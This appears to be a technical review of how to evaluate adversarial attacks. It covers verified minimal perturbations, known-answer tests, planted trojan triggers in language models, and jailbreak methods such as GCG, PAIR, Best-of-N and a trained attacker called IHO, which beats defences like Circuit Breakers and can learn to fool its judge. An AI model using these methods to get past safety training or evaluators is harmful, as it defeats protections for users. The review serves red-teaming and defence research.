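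In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) instead measured the smallest change that fools the classifier. They took ten images of digits and tried to make a tiny network classify each one as each of the nine other digits. They started with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to find a small change that produces the chosen answer. They then used the verifier Reluplex to search for smaller changes, narrowing the range until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

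When the measure was the largest change to any pixel, the attack came within about 12% of the proven minimum on average. This average covers only the cases in which Reluplex finished, which were 38 of 90 on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on an adversarially trained version. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the smallest change the attack found.

An attack that slightly overestimates the distance to the nearest failure can miss that failure completely. Suppose the nearest failure changes pixels by up to 0.095, but the nearest one the attack finds changes them by up to 0.105. With a limit of 0.1, the tester would wrongly record the image as robust. This probably explains why PGD's misses cluster at the edge of the allowed set.

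Carlini and colleagues traced the large errors to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction and getting stuck in a poor local minimum. When they first moved the image a little towards the proven best answer, gradient descent found it. Random first steps didn't help much, so extra restarts would probably not have closed the gap.

The averages support the paper's conclusion that gradient attacks are close to optimal on this network. The exact answers also showed that adversarial training had really helped, rather than only defeating existing attacks. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the smallest successful change by a factor of 4.2, and no future attack can overturn that result because these minimums are exact.

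### How far exact methods reach in 2026

The network that Carlini and colleagues verified had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The largest in Tjeng and colleagues' study had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of its images. Verifiers have improved much since then, but a network's size is still a poor guide to whether they can verify it, because the training method and the allowed set matter so much. *FocusBranch* (2026), which handles attackers who may change only a limited number of inputs, reports tests on networks of up to thousands of neurons and leaves language models to future work.

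*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that the attention layers in transformers, the design behind language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input and then apply a smooth function called softmax. Neither operation consists of straight pieces, so the on-off encoding for ReLUs does not cover them.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes small vision transformers that their developers cut to two or three layers, with three attention heads each, because transformers are hard to verify. These models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A tester who wants to test a language-model attack on problems with a known answer therefore needs another source of failures.

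### Brute force on GPT-2

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models output short toxic phrases in the middle of harmless conversations. The attacker could add 30 tokens to the user's message but could not change the marker that the chat program always placed between the attack and the reply. The initial result looked reassuring.

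They used two gradient attacks: GBDA, which works on blends of tokens, and ARCA, which changes one token at a time. ARCA shortlists tokens by combining gradient estimates taken at several random tokens, then computes the exact objective for each token on the list. The table gives success rates in percent for attack tokens placed before and after the user's question.

| | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
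|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA, trained to chat | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Vicuna was the only one of the three models with training meant to prevent harmful output, but its low attack success rate could just as well come from a search that can't easily control the output from distant tokens. Moving the attack tokens to the other side of the question cut ARCA's success on LLaMA, which had no such training, from 61% to 2%.

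To find out whether the attacks were good enough to judge Vicuna, Carlini and colleagues built tests on GPT-2, an older and smaller model:

1. Take a short text from Wikipedia that nearly always leads to the same next word. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, all of the same length, and record what GPT-2 writes each time. If there are too many possible sequences to try them all, use a million random ones.
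3. Choose the rarest output as the target. If the added text contains an opening bracket, for example, GPT-2 may write a closing bracket after "Barack".
4. Give the attack the text, the target and the same number of tokens to fill. It passes if it finds any sequence that produces the target.

The targets were harmless, with a prevalence of one in a million. The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. Across eight sets of tests, ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. Given twice as many tokens as the original solution, they solved 14.6% and 6.2%. Given ten times as many, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

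Brute force scored 100% only because Carlini and colleagues had built the tests from outputs that brute force had already found. The tests therefore show that ARCA and GBDA are weak, not that brute force is the better attack in general. A fair comparison would run a new random search and give every method the same amount of computation. If one sequence in a million works, a million new draws would find one about 63% of the time. Even that figure may be too high, because an output that appeared once in a million draws may be rarer than one in a million and have appeared by luck.

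Carlini and colleagues then used PGD on image pixels to attack models that accept both images and text. They put no real limit on the size of the change and allowed at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all four model versions. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, converts images into embeddings that Vicuna can read and passes them to Vicuna, which keeps its original weights. So image attacks always succeeded against a language model that had resisted 92% of ARCA's best text attacks.

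This proves that some embeddings make such a model produce toxic text, but those embeddings might not match any sequence of real tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better search would also find text that worked. Later in 2023, GCG succeeded on Vicuna at a somewhat different task, which strongly supports the conjecture.

### Planting a failure in the defence itself

A test on GPT-2 can't reveal how an attack copes with the peculiarities of some other model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, dealt with this for image classifiers by turning the defence under test into its own known-answer problem. Their binarisation test works on one image at a time:

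1. Sample many altered versions of the image from well inside the allowed set, and one or more from its outer boundary.
2. Run them through every layer of the classifier except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner images from the boundary images without a single error. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-category classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

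The unaltered image counts as an inner image, so every boundary image is a guaranteed failure that the attack could find. The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that disrupts gradients remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's scores to match the old ones, because very large or very small scores can by themselves make a weak attack fail.

The researchers applied the test to thirteen published defences and required an attack to succeed on 95% of images. Eleven of the original attacks fell short. One succeeded only 4% of the time because the evaluation code mistakenly let certain running statistics in the network change during the attack. After fixing this error and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the researchers scored 100% on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

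Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the ordinary test if the detector rarely flags the altered classifier's failures. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a reversed version, in which the attack must find a failure that the detector flags. One published attack scored 26% on the ordinary version and 63% on the reversed one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

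The difficulty of the test matters as much as the score. Three attacks on one defence left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. Moving the new classifier's decision boundary closer to the planted images made the two weaker attacks fail more often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. An easier test would not have separated the three. If the test is too hard, however, even an attack that works well on the real defence may fail.

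Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack passes, then running a random search with about as many tries as the attack used. A pass alone means little, because the tester chose a difficulty the attack could handle. The useful evidence is how much better the attack does than random search.

Researchers can also plant failures that good attacks do not find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) does this to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe. Of its 26 models, 22 contain at least seven planted failures that none of a set of strong attacks found. Most of these failures lie very close to the decision boundary. The benchmark proves that a network can pass a strong attack search and still have failures among the allowed inputs. It doesn't measure how common such failures are in ordinary networks, because its creators trained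 the models to contain them and kept only the failures that the attacks missed. Ladner and colleagues included a new version of the benchmark in the 2026 verification competition.

### Planted triggers in a language model

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, planted failures in language models on a larger scale. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers trained a model to output 100 specific strings, each in response to any of ten secret trigger phrases. Competitors received all the strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

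The organisers scored each entry on how closely its triggers resembled the planted ones, and on how closely the model's output matched the target string when given one of those triggers. Both scores measure overlap in words and phrases and range from 0 to 1. The table gives results for the smaller of the two models, which has 1.4 billion parameters. UAT is Wallace and colleagues' gradient-guided search for universal triggers.

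| Search | Resemblance to planted triggers | Match with target output |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any of the target strings, but there is no sign that it recovered the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues do not report how many triggers were recovered exactly, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance to the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later review of the same results, reports that the best entry scored only 0.027 above random sampling and questions whether trigger reconstruction methods are reliable enough for auditing models.

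One reason is that the planted triggers were often not the best inputs for the searches' own objectives. When researchers started a search at a planted trigger, it moved away to a higher-scoring input, so a more powerful search of the same kind would leave the planted trigger even more reliably. The winning search was nearly perfect at finding some input that caused the failure, which is all a tester needs. But it did no better than guessing at identifying the phrase a saboteur hid in the model, which is what an auditor wants to know. Cryptographic methods might also make some triggers provably hard to find.

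The test also showed how much the details of an attack matter. The published GCG code scored 0.068 for matching the target, while the winning version scored 0.987. Some of that improvement may have come from the 200 known triggers that the competition supplied, which a real auditor would not have. One team found that a search converged much faster when it started from a known trigger, even one for an unrelated string.

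### Does the score predict anything about the real target?

A known-answer test is useful only if a search's performance on it, good or bad, carries over to the model the tester cares about. There is some good evidence that poor performance carries over. Zimmermann and colleagues ran their test on thirteen defences, two of which had no known break at the time. The original attacks failed the test for both, and stronger attacks then broke both defences. The GPT-2 tests also gave a correct warning about Vicuna before GCG appeared.

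But a search can fail the test and still succeed on the target. In four of the thirteen cases, the improved attack that broke the defence also scored below 95%. ARCA solved 11.1% of the known-answer tests on GPT-2, yet made the same model output toxic phrases in up to 84% of attempts. Carlini and colleagues argued that an attack which fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on an aligned model, because GPT-2 is easier to attack. Their argument doesn't account for the difficulty of the task. Producing a one-in-a-million output from GPT-2 may well be harder than producing a more common kind of failure from a newer model. The tests did at least rank ARCA and GBDA correctly, since ARCA did better on all three models.

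Passing the test is weaker evidence that an attack is adequate than it may seem. Two of the thirteen flawed evaluations passed, compared with nine of the thirteen improved ones. If these proportions hold generally, the improved attacks are all adequate, and nine out of ten evaluations of new defences are too weak, then about two-thirds of the evaluations that pass will still be too weak. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate. The test may also do worse on new defences, because Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to each defence already knowing that most of them were broken.

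Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* that small problems can also give the wrong ranking of attacks. They trained small transformers on sequences made from only two tokens, so they could score all 64 possible six-token prompts. They then compared GCG with their own method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, which samples many sequences from the model without a prompt. It uses these samples to estimate the model's prior over the kinds of source its data could come from, and to work out which prompt would favour a chosen behaviour. After the sampling, it needs no further runs of the model and no gradients through it.

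With six tokens, every method found the best prompt for imitating a chosen distribution of outputs on the simpler of two models. On the other model, the new method's prompts mostly ranked between 1st and 3rd out of 64, while GCG's average rank was between 5th and 16th, depending on the target. The best of ten prompts drawn at random would rank about 6th on average, so GCG did no better than a very small random search on most of these problems.

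With 50 tokens there are about $10^{15}$ prompts, too many to score, so Baker and colleagues could only compare the methods with each other. One task was to make the second model continue with correctly balanced brackets. With six tokens, a version of the new method found the best possible prompt in all ten runs. With 50 tokens, GCG's prompts produced balanced brackets 61% of the time, and the new method's about 2%. A tester who used the six-token results to choose between the two would have picked the much weaker attack for 50 tokens. On the imitation task, though, the new method kept its lead on most targets.

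These are toy models, and few real tests will mislead so badly. But known-answer problems differ from real targets in ways that are hard to avoid. Most of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly were trained in ways designed to make robustness provable, which may also make them unusually easy problems for PGD. Brute-force search supplies only failures common enough for it to find. The binarisation test stays closest to the target, but it plants failures at random points on the edge of the allowed set, and natural failures may lie elsewhere.

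The tests also don't check whether the attacker's objective is right. One of the two flawed evaluations that passed the binarisation test used a good search with the wrong goal. It moved images away from the category the classifier had chosen instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the altered classifier always starts with the right answer. The GPT-2 tests have the same limitation because they specify the exact token to produce, whereas someone testing a chatbot for harmful replies also has to choose the target text.

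## Jailbreaks: the wrong objective and the unexplored prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful help, such as writing a convincing phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the help anyway. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give a formal definition. The attacker turns a harmful request p into another prompt T(p), and the attack on a model M succeeds if

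$$\mathrm{Judge}(M(T(p)),\, p) = \text{true}.$$

The judge compares the reply with the original request, because the rewritten prompt may disguise what the attacker wants.

Even a perfect search over GCG's suffixes could miss a jailbreak, either because it optimizes for something other than harmful output or because the prompts that work are not suffixes. If a developer puts filters around the model, there may also be no usable gradient.

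### Optimising the opening of the reply

GCG scores a prompt only by how likely the model is to begin its reply with an agreeable opening. Suppose one prompt gets that opening 90% of the time, but only 2% of those replies are harmful. Another gets it 30% of the time, and half of those replies are harmful. If neither prompt produces harm in any other way, the first gets a harmful reply 1.8% of the time and the second 15%, yet GCG scores the first higher. Harmful replies that open differently also don't improve a prompt's score.

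In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add that the usual target sentences are hard to reach because they follow a rigid pattern that many modern models would rarely write. A target can also fail to match its request. One HarmBench request asks for a script for one kind of scam, but its target sentence names another. GCG followed the target and elicited the wrong scam.

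An obvious remedy is to optimize for harmful replies directly. A variant called REINFORCE-GCG keeps GCG's suffix search but guides it with a judge's scores of replies sampled along the way. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG and REINFORCE-GCG on 100 HarmBench requests and counted an attack as successful if any of 50 replies was harmful. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG |
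|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 73 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 68 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 37 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 12 | 13 |

The better objective helped on some models but made almost no difference against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its harmful output, often turning it into gibberish.

Another result counts against blaming the objective for everything. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG makes refusals rarer, but on most models it doesn't make the replies that aren't refusals more harmful. They expected this from an objective that rewards only agreement. But REINFORCE-GCG showed the same pattern, even when its internal judge also scored the final results, and they could not explain why.

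They also tried an objective that has no target sentence or judge and only makes the first word of the reply as unpredictable as possible. After 250 steps, with 50 replies per prompt, it came within 8 points of the standard objective on all four models and did slightly better on two. Since this objective involves neither agreement nor harm, its similar performance suggests that the standard objective works largely by disrupting the refusal.

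### Prompts that a suffix search never tries

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a short, odd suffix. Other attackers rephrase the request, hide it inside an ordinary-looking task, or build up to it over a conversation. If attackers may use any prompt or conversation, the worst case among suffixes is only a lower bound on the worst case overall.

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on 10 models released between 2023 and 2025. PRS, the random suffix search with a hand-written template, succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests on six of them. The table shows success rates, in percent, for the other four models. ReNeLLM disguises the request as part of a harmless task, and ActorBreaker works through a conversation.

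| | Template and suffix | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 68.5 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 79.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 27 | 25 |

A tester who chose the attack that worked best on the other six models would have concluded that these four were nearly immune. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but testers could make the same mistake with any model.

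Defences can widen the gap in success rates between kinds of prompt. On Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request, by 91%. It cut that of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, by 76%, and that of ActorBreaker, which uses a long conversation, by only 24%. Given the rates that Xu, Hu and colleagues report for the undefended model, the attacks would still succeed roughly 1%, 9% and 51% of the time. The researchers suggest the difference arises because safety training consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges, so a long conversation is less like what the model was trained on.

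### How filters and sampling break the gradient

To improve a prompt by following the gradient of harm, a tester would have to back-propagate the judge's score through the reply and into the prompt. This fails where the model picks each word, because the probabilities of the next word change smoothly with the input, but the chosen word either stays the same or switches to another.

GCG avoids this problem by fixing the target sentence in advance, so it can compute the gradient of that sentence's probability without sampling. This is part of the reason GCG targets an agreeable opening, and replacing that target with a better objective brings back the sampling problem.

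Filters also make attack search harder. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues wrap some of their target models in a detector that replaces harmful output with a fixed refusal. Every blocked prompt then gets the same reply, so small improvements make no visible difference, much like the flat steps of the rounding model. Commercial services may also run undisclosed filters.

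Gradient attacks may be able to get around this obstacle. A detector is usually a neural network, so a tester who has its weights can compute gradients for it too. REINFORCE-GCG gets past the sampling step by scoring whole replies. Limbach and colleagues treated GCG as inapplicable to the filtered models and did not test a version adapted to them, so their results don't show that every gradient attack would fail on those models.

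### Searches that use only the replies

Best-of-N makes random changes to the request, such as altered capitals or scrambled words, and sends each version to the model until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out. It learns nothing from failed attempts and relies on having many tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates how much that can achieve. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

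$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^K,$$

which is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 400.

PAIR uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker proposes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and writes a revised prompt. It can write fluent prompts and change its approach between attempts, but its weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing lasting from its successes.

Other methods train the attacker. One of them is Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, or IHO, which Limbach and colleagues introduced in 2026. It works in cycles:

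1. The attacker, a language model that fills in blanks in a text, writes many prompts for each harmful request.
2. The target model answers them, and a judge scores each answer for harm.
3. For each request, the highest-scoring prompts become preferred examples and the lowest-scoring ones become rejected examples.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the preferred ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
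5. The improved attacker writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

IHO uses gradients only to adjust the attacker's own weights, which, unlike words, can change by small amounts. The attacker writes real tokens, so there is no rounding error. IHO needs only text from the target, so the target's filters and sampling don't interfere with computing the gradients.

### GCG against IHO

Limbach and colleagues compared these methods on 60 requests, or "behaviours", from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded on a behaviour if a judge called StrongREJECT gave any reply a harm score above 0.8 out of 1. Each attack could use 512 replies per behaviour, except the default version of PAIR, which makes fewer attempts.

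Besides Circuit Breakers, the defences included latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, and continuous adversarial training, which uses disturbances to its input embeddings instead. The table gives success rates in percent. "Untrained IHO" is the existing attack that IHO starts from. It uses the same attacker model but doesn't train it on the target.

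| | GCG | PAIR, default | PAIR, 512 replies | Best-of-N | Untrained IHO | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 85 | 60 | 83 | 50 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 19 | 33 | 73 | 58 | 73 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 32 | 62 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 17 | 55 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 57 |

On Qwen-7B, which had no added defence, GCG did almost as well as IHO. On the three defended models, GCG found almost no successful attacks, while IHO succeeded on more than half of the behaviours. A tester who checked GCG on Qwen-7B first would have had good reason to trust it, but would then have underestimated the defended models' failures by 45 to 62 points, if the judge was right.

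These results don't show that black-box searches are better in general. Best-of-N and default PAIR did much worse than GCG on Qwen-7B and also scored close to zero on the defended models. But Best-of-N beat GCG on the ordinary Llama-3-8B, where it tied with IHO.

The budget of 512 replies also excludes the search itself. IHO's training used about 1,500 further replies per behaviour, and GCG tested hundreds of candidate suffixes in each of its 500 steps. But IHO still outperformed GCG on behaviours it was not trained on. On 40 such behaviours, it scored 72%, 45% and 53% on the three defences, in the order of the table, compared with 0%, 10% and 0% for GCG.

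IHO differs from GCG in both its objective and the prompts it can write, so the headline comparison doesn't show which difference matters more. On Circuit Breakers, using the untrained IHO attacker, a language model, to write the prompts raised success from 0% to 32%, and training it against the judge raised success to 62%. On the other two defences, most of the gain came with the training. REINFORCE-GCG barely improved on GCG against Circuit Breakers, which is consistent with suffixes being a large part of the problem there. A cleaner test would give the IHO attacker GCG's objective and change nothing else.

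### Do 60 behaviours support the new ranking?

GCG succeeded least often against Circuit Breakers (0%), then continuous adversarial training (2%), then latent adversarial training (10%). IHO's success rates were in the opposite order, at 55% against latent adversarial training, 57% against continuous adversarial training and 62% against Circuit Breakers. A developer choosing a defence would want to know whether this reversal is real.

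The standard error of a success rate s measured on n behaviours is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

With n = 60, each of IHO's three rates has a standard error of about 6 points. The 7-point difference between 62% and 55% has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

Comparing the defences one behaviour at a time would not establish the ranking here, although it can reduce noise because all of them were tested on the same behaviours. The rates correspond to 37 successes out of 60 against Circuit Breakers and 33 out of 60 against the other defence. Even if IHO broke Circuit Breakers on every behaviour where it broke the other defence, and on four more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

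GCG's own ranking has somewhat better support. GCG succeeded on 6 behaviours under latent adversarial training and none under Circuit Breakers, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

The 40 held-out behaviours strengthen the case for a reversal. On these, IHO succeeds 72% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 45% against latent adversarial training, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Over all 100 behaviours the figures are 66% and 51%, about 2.2 standard errors apart. This is moderate evidence that IHO breaks Circuit Breakers more often, but it doesn't come from the 60 behaviours in the main comparison. These calculations also don't account for how much retraining the attacker would change the results. The result for the model trained with continuous adversarial training may partly reflect an older base model, because its source is listed as a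 Llama 2 model, while the other two are versions of Llama 3.

### Could the gains be judge errors?

The more replies an attack collects, the more chances the judge has to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K replies is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With 512 replies, a perfectly safe model would appear to have a 40% attack success rate if the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and over 99% if it wrongly flags one in a hundred. If the error rate also varies between attacks, the judge can rank them in the wrong order.

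A trained attacker may also learn to write prompts whose replies fool the judge. This risk is especially high for IHO because StrongREJECT both provides its training signal and scores the main results.

To measure how much the judge overstated success, one of the researchers labelled replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The largest error was for the untrained version of IHO on Circuit Breakers, where the success rate was 36.7% according to the judge but 11.7% according to the human labels. The paper's finding that judges can overstate success "by up to 213%" comes from this case. The labels also lowered IHO's own rates, most of all on Circuit Breakers, though IHO stayed clearly ahead of the untrained version.

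For attacks with many flagged replies, the correction is itself an estimate. If people confirm a share q of the flagged replies, Limbach and colleagues give a behaviour with K flagged replies a success probability of 1 − (1 − q)^K. With q = 30% and ten flagged replies, that is 97%. But if the judge flagged the same harmless answer ten times, the true probability is zero. The correction also can't account for harmful replies that the judge missed, because people check only the flagged ones.

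As another check, Limbach and colleagues rescored the held-out results with a second judge, HarmBench's own classifier, which IHO had not trained against. The table gives success rates in percent before and after training the attacker.

| | StrongREJECT, before | StrongREJECT, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 25 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| Latent adversarial training | 23 | 45 | 33 | 53 |
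| Continuous adversarial training | 23 | 53 | 28 | 53 |

On the two adversarially trained models, the judges give largely similar estimates of how much the training helped. On Circuit Breakers, a gain of 47 points under StrongREJECT falls to 10 under HarmBench's classifier, which is less than one standard error with 40 behaviours. Some of IHO's apparent success there may well be an ability to get high scores from StrongREJECT. The evidence for a reversed ranking is also weaker under HarmBench's classifier, which puts the three defences at 60%, 53% and 53%.

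Judge error is a much less convincing explanation for the whole gap between GCG and IHO. Against latent and continuous adversarial training, IHO's success rate was near or above 50% under both judges, while GCG found failures on at most 10% of behaviours under StrongREJECT. IHO also did well against GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 reasoning model whose provider runs an undisclosed content filter. With 128 attempts per behaviour, the success rate was 85% for an attacker trained on GLM, 92.5% for one trained on a Qwen model, and 27.5% for the untrained version. Limbach and colleagues report that the GLM-trained attacker's rate stayed high after correction with human labels.

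The results also depend heavily on the threshold for success. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised IHO's success rate to 100% on all three defences, so the rate no longer distinguished them. GCG's rate on latent adversarial training rose from 10% to 48%. Part of the original gap between IHO and GCG on that defence therefore came from how harmful the replies were, rather than from whether GCG could get past the refusal.

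Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 examples. The combination wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. Such a judge makes a model look safer than it is when a tester examines one reply per request. When a tester examines many replies, false alarms can still make a model look less safe than it is. At 2.3% per reply, and with independent errors, a safe model has an even chance of at least one false success within 30 replies.

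Xu, Hu and colleagues found that judges often rely on surface cues, such as the agreeable opening that GCG optimizes for, or misread harmful content in a fictional setting. A judge made of several cooperating language models came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate measured by people, while a judge that asked one model a yes-or-no question was off by 11.66 points. The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. For its two-way comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes, which a stricter study would not.

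### Sampling more than one reply

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Standard GCG tests only one reply, after its search has finished. Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 replies instead. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent.

| | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 |
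| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 6 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 3 | 12 |

So GCG had often found a prompt that worked some of the time, and the test had missed it. Collecting more replies takes little computation compared with the search, since one GCG step on Llama 3.1 uses about as much as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens each.

Judge errors affect these figures too. Two people checked 400 replies that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful and confirmed 59% of those from single-reply tests. They confirmed 54% of those from runs where only one of the sampled replies was flagged. Most successful runs had several flagged replies, so Beyer and colleagues estimate that the success rates at 50 replies fall only slightly after correction. Their estimate treats the errors as independent, so the actual drop may be larger.

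Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply and less robust with 50. Beyer and colleagues suggest that Gemma is more prone to rare but severe failures. But with 100 requests, each difference between the models is only a little over one standard error, so the change in ranking could be noise. The increase from one reply to 50 is far too large to be noise.

Repeated sampling can produce harmful replies even without an attack. Beyer and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 3.1 and scored the replies with StrongREJECT. The model gave at least one reply scored as harmful on 12% of requests when sampled once, 31% when sampled 10 times and 61% when sampled 1,000 times. If every request had the same 12% chance each time, 10 samples would have given 72%. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain requests, and a tester can't predict the risk of many attempts by assuming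 that every request fails at the average rate.

Attacks that collect many replies may not be searching at all. Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each prompt from every step of five attacks and compared the results with those for each attack's first prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found prompts that were more likely to get a harmful reply. AutoDAN and BEAST each improved on only one of the four models. For most of these attacks, then, sending the first prompt repeatedly would have worked about as well as trying to improve it. Because GCG's gradient-guided search does make progress on many models, its near-zero scores on defended ones are easy to mistake for robustness.

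## What a red team may conclude when it finds nothing

A red team attacks a model, by hand or with software, to find its failures before somebody else does. A team that ran only GCG on the three defended chatbots could truthfully report that it had found almost nothing. To go further and call the models robust, it would need an argument like this:

1. The search found no failure.
2. It would probably have found one if one existed.
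3. The allowed set covers the threats that matter.
4. The judge would have recognised a failure.
5. Therefore the model is probably robust.

IHO succeeded on the same models, so the GCG team's argument fails at step 2 if its allowed set was every prompt, or at step 3 if the set was only suffixes.

### What evidence the argument needs

Finding nothing means little without the number of attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. If the true rate is 0.1%, the tester has a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one.

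To show that the search would have found a failure, the tester needs its detection rate, the share of existing failures it finds. Known-answer tests provide an estimate, but it may not hold for the real target. Occasionally, a system's design can justify confidence instead. Nasr and colleagues did not test a group of defences in which an AI agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text. That text cannot change the plan, so their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. Such a design is a much better reason for confidence than a failed search, but it suits only some tasks and makes the agent noticeably less useful.

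The red team needs to compare the inputs its search allowed with what real users can do. If users can hold a long conversation with the model, a search limited to single messages leaves out part of the threat.

The most important thing to measure about a judge is how many harmful replies it misses. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o judged jailbreaks that some people had written and others had confirmed. It marked between 6% and 12% of them harmless, depending on the model under attack. But reviewers found no mistakes in 100 replies to automated attacks that GPT-4o had marked harmless. A judge that works well on one kind of attack may therefore be worse on another.

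Changes that make a judge better for reporting successful attacks can also make it slightly worse for supporting a claim that there were none. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) compared a panel of three language models with human labels on 1,100 replies. With the StrongREJECT scoring rules, on average 67% of the replies that the panel flagged were harmful according to the human labels. New rules raised that to 91%, but the share of harmful replies that the panel missed rose from 9% to 14%.

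### How far a null result should move the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a null result, meaning a search that found nothing, should lower the probability that a failure exists. Let p be that probability before the search and d the detection rate. If a failure exists, the search misses it with probability 1 − d. If none exists, the search finds nothing, provided the judge raises no false alarms. So

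$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a failure, then runs a search and finds nothing. If the search detects 11.1% of failures, as ARCA did in the known-answer tests on GPT-2, the probability falls only to 47%, so the tester has learned almost nothing. If the search detects 90% of failures, the probability falls to 9%.

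However, the detection rate also has to account for the allowed set and the judge. Suppose the allowed set contains 70% of the failures an attacker could exploit, the search finds 90% of those, and the judge recognises 90% of what the search finds. The overall detection rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%, so the null result leaves a 30% chance of a failure instead of 9%.

The starting probability matters as much as the search.

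| Overall detection rate | Chance of a failure after a null result, starting from 50% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 47% | 94% |
| 57% | 30% | 89% |
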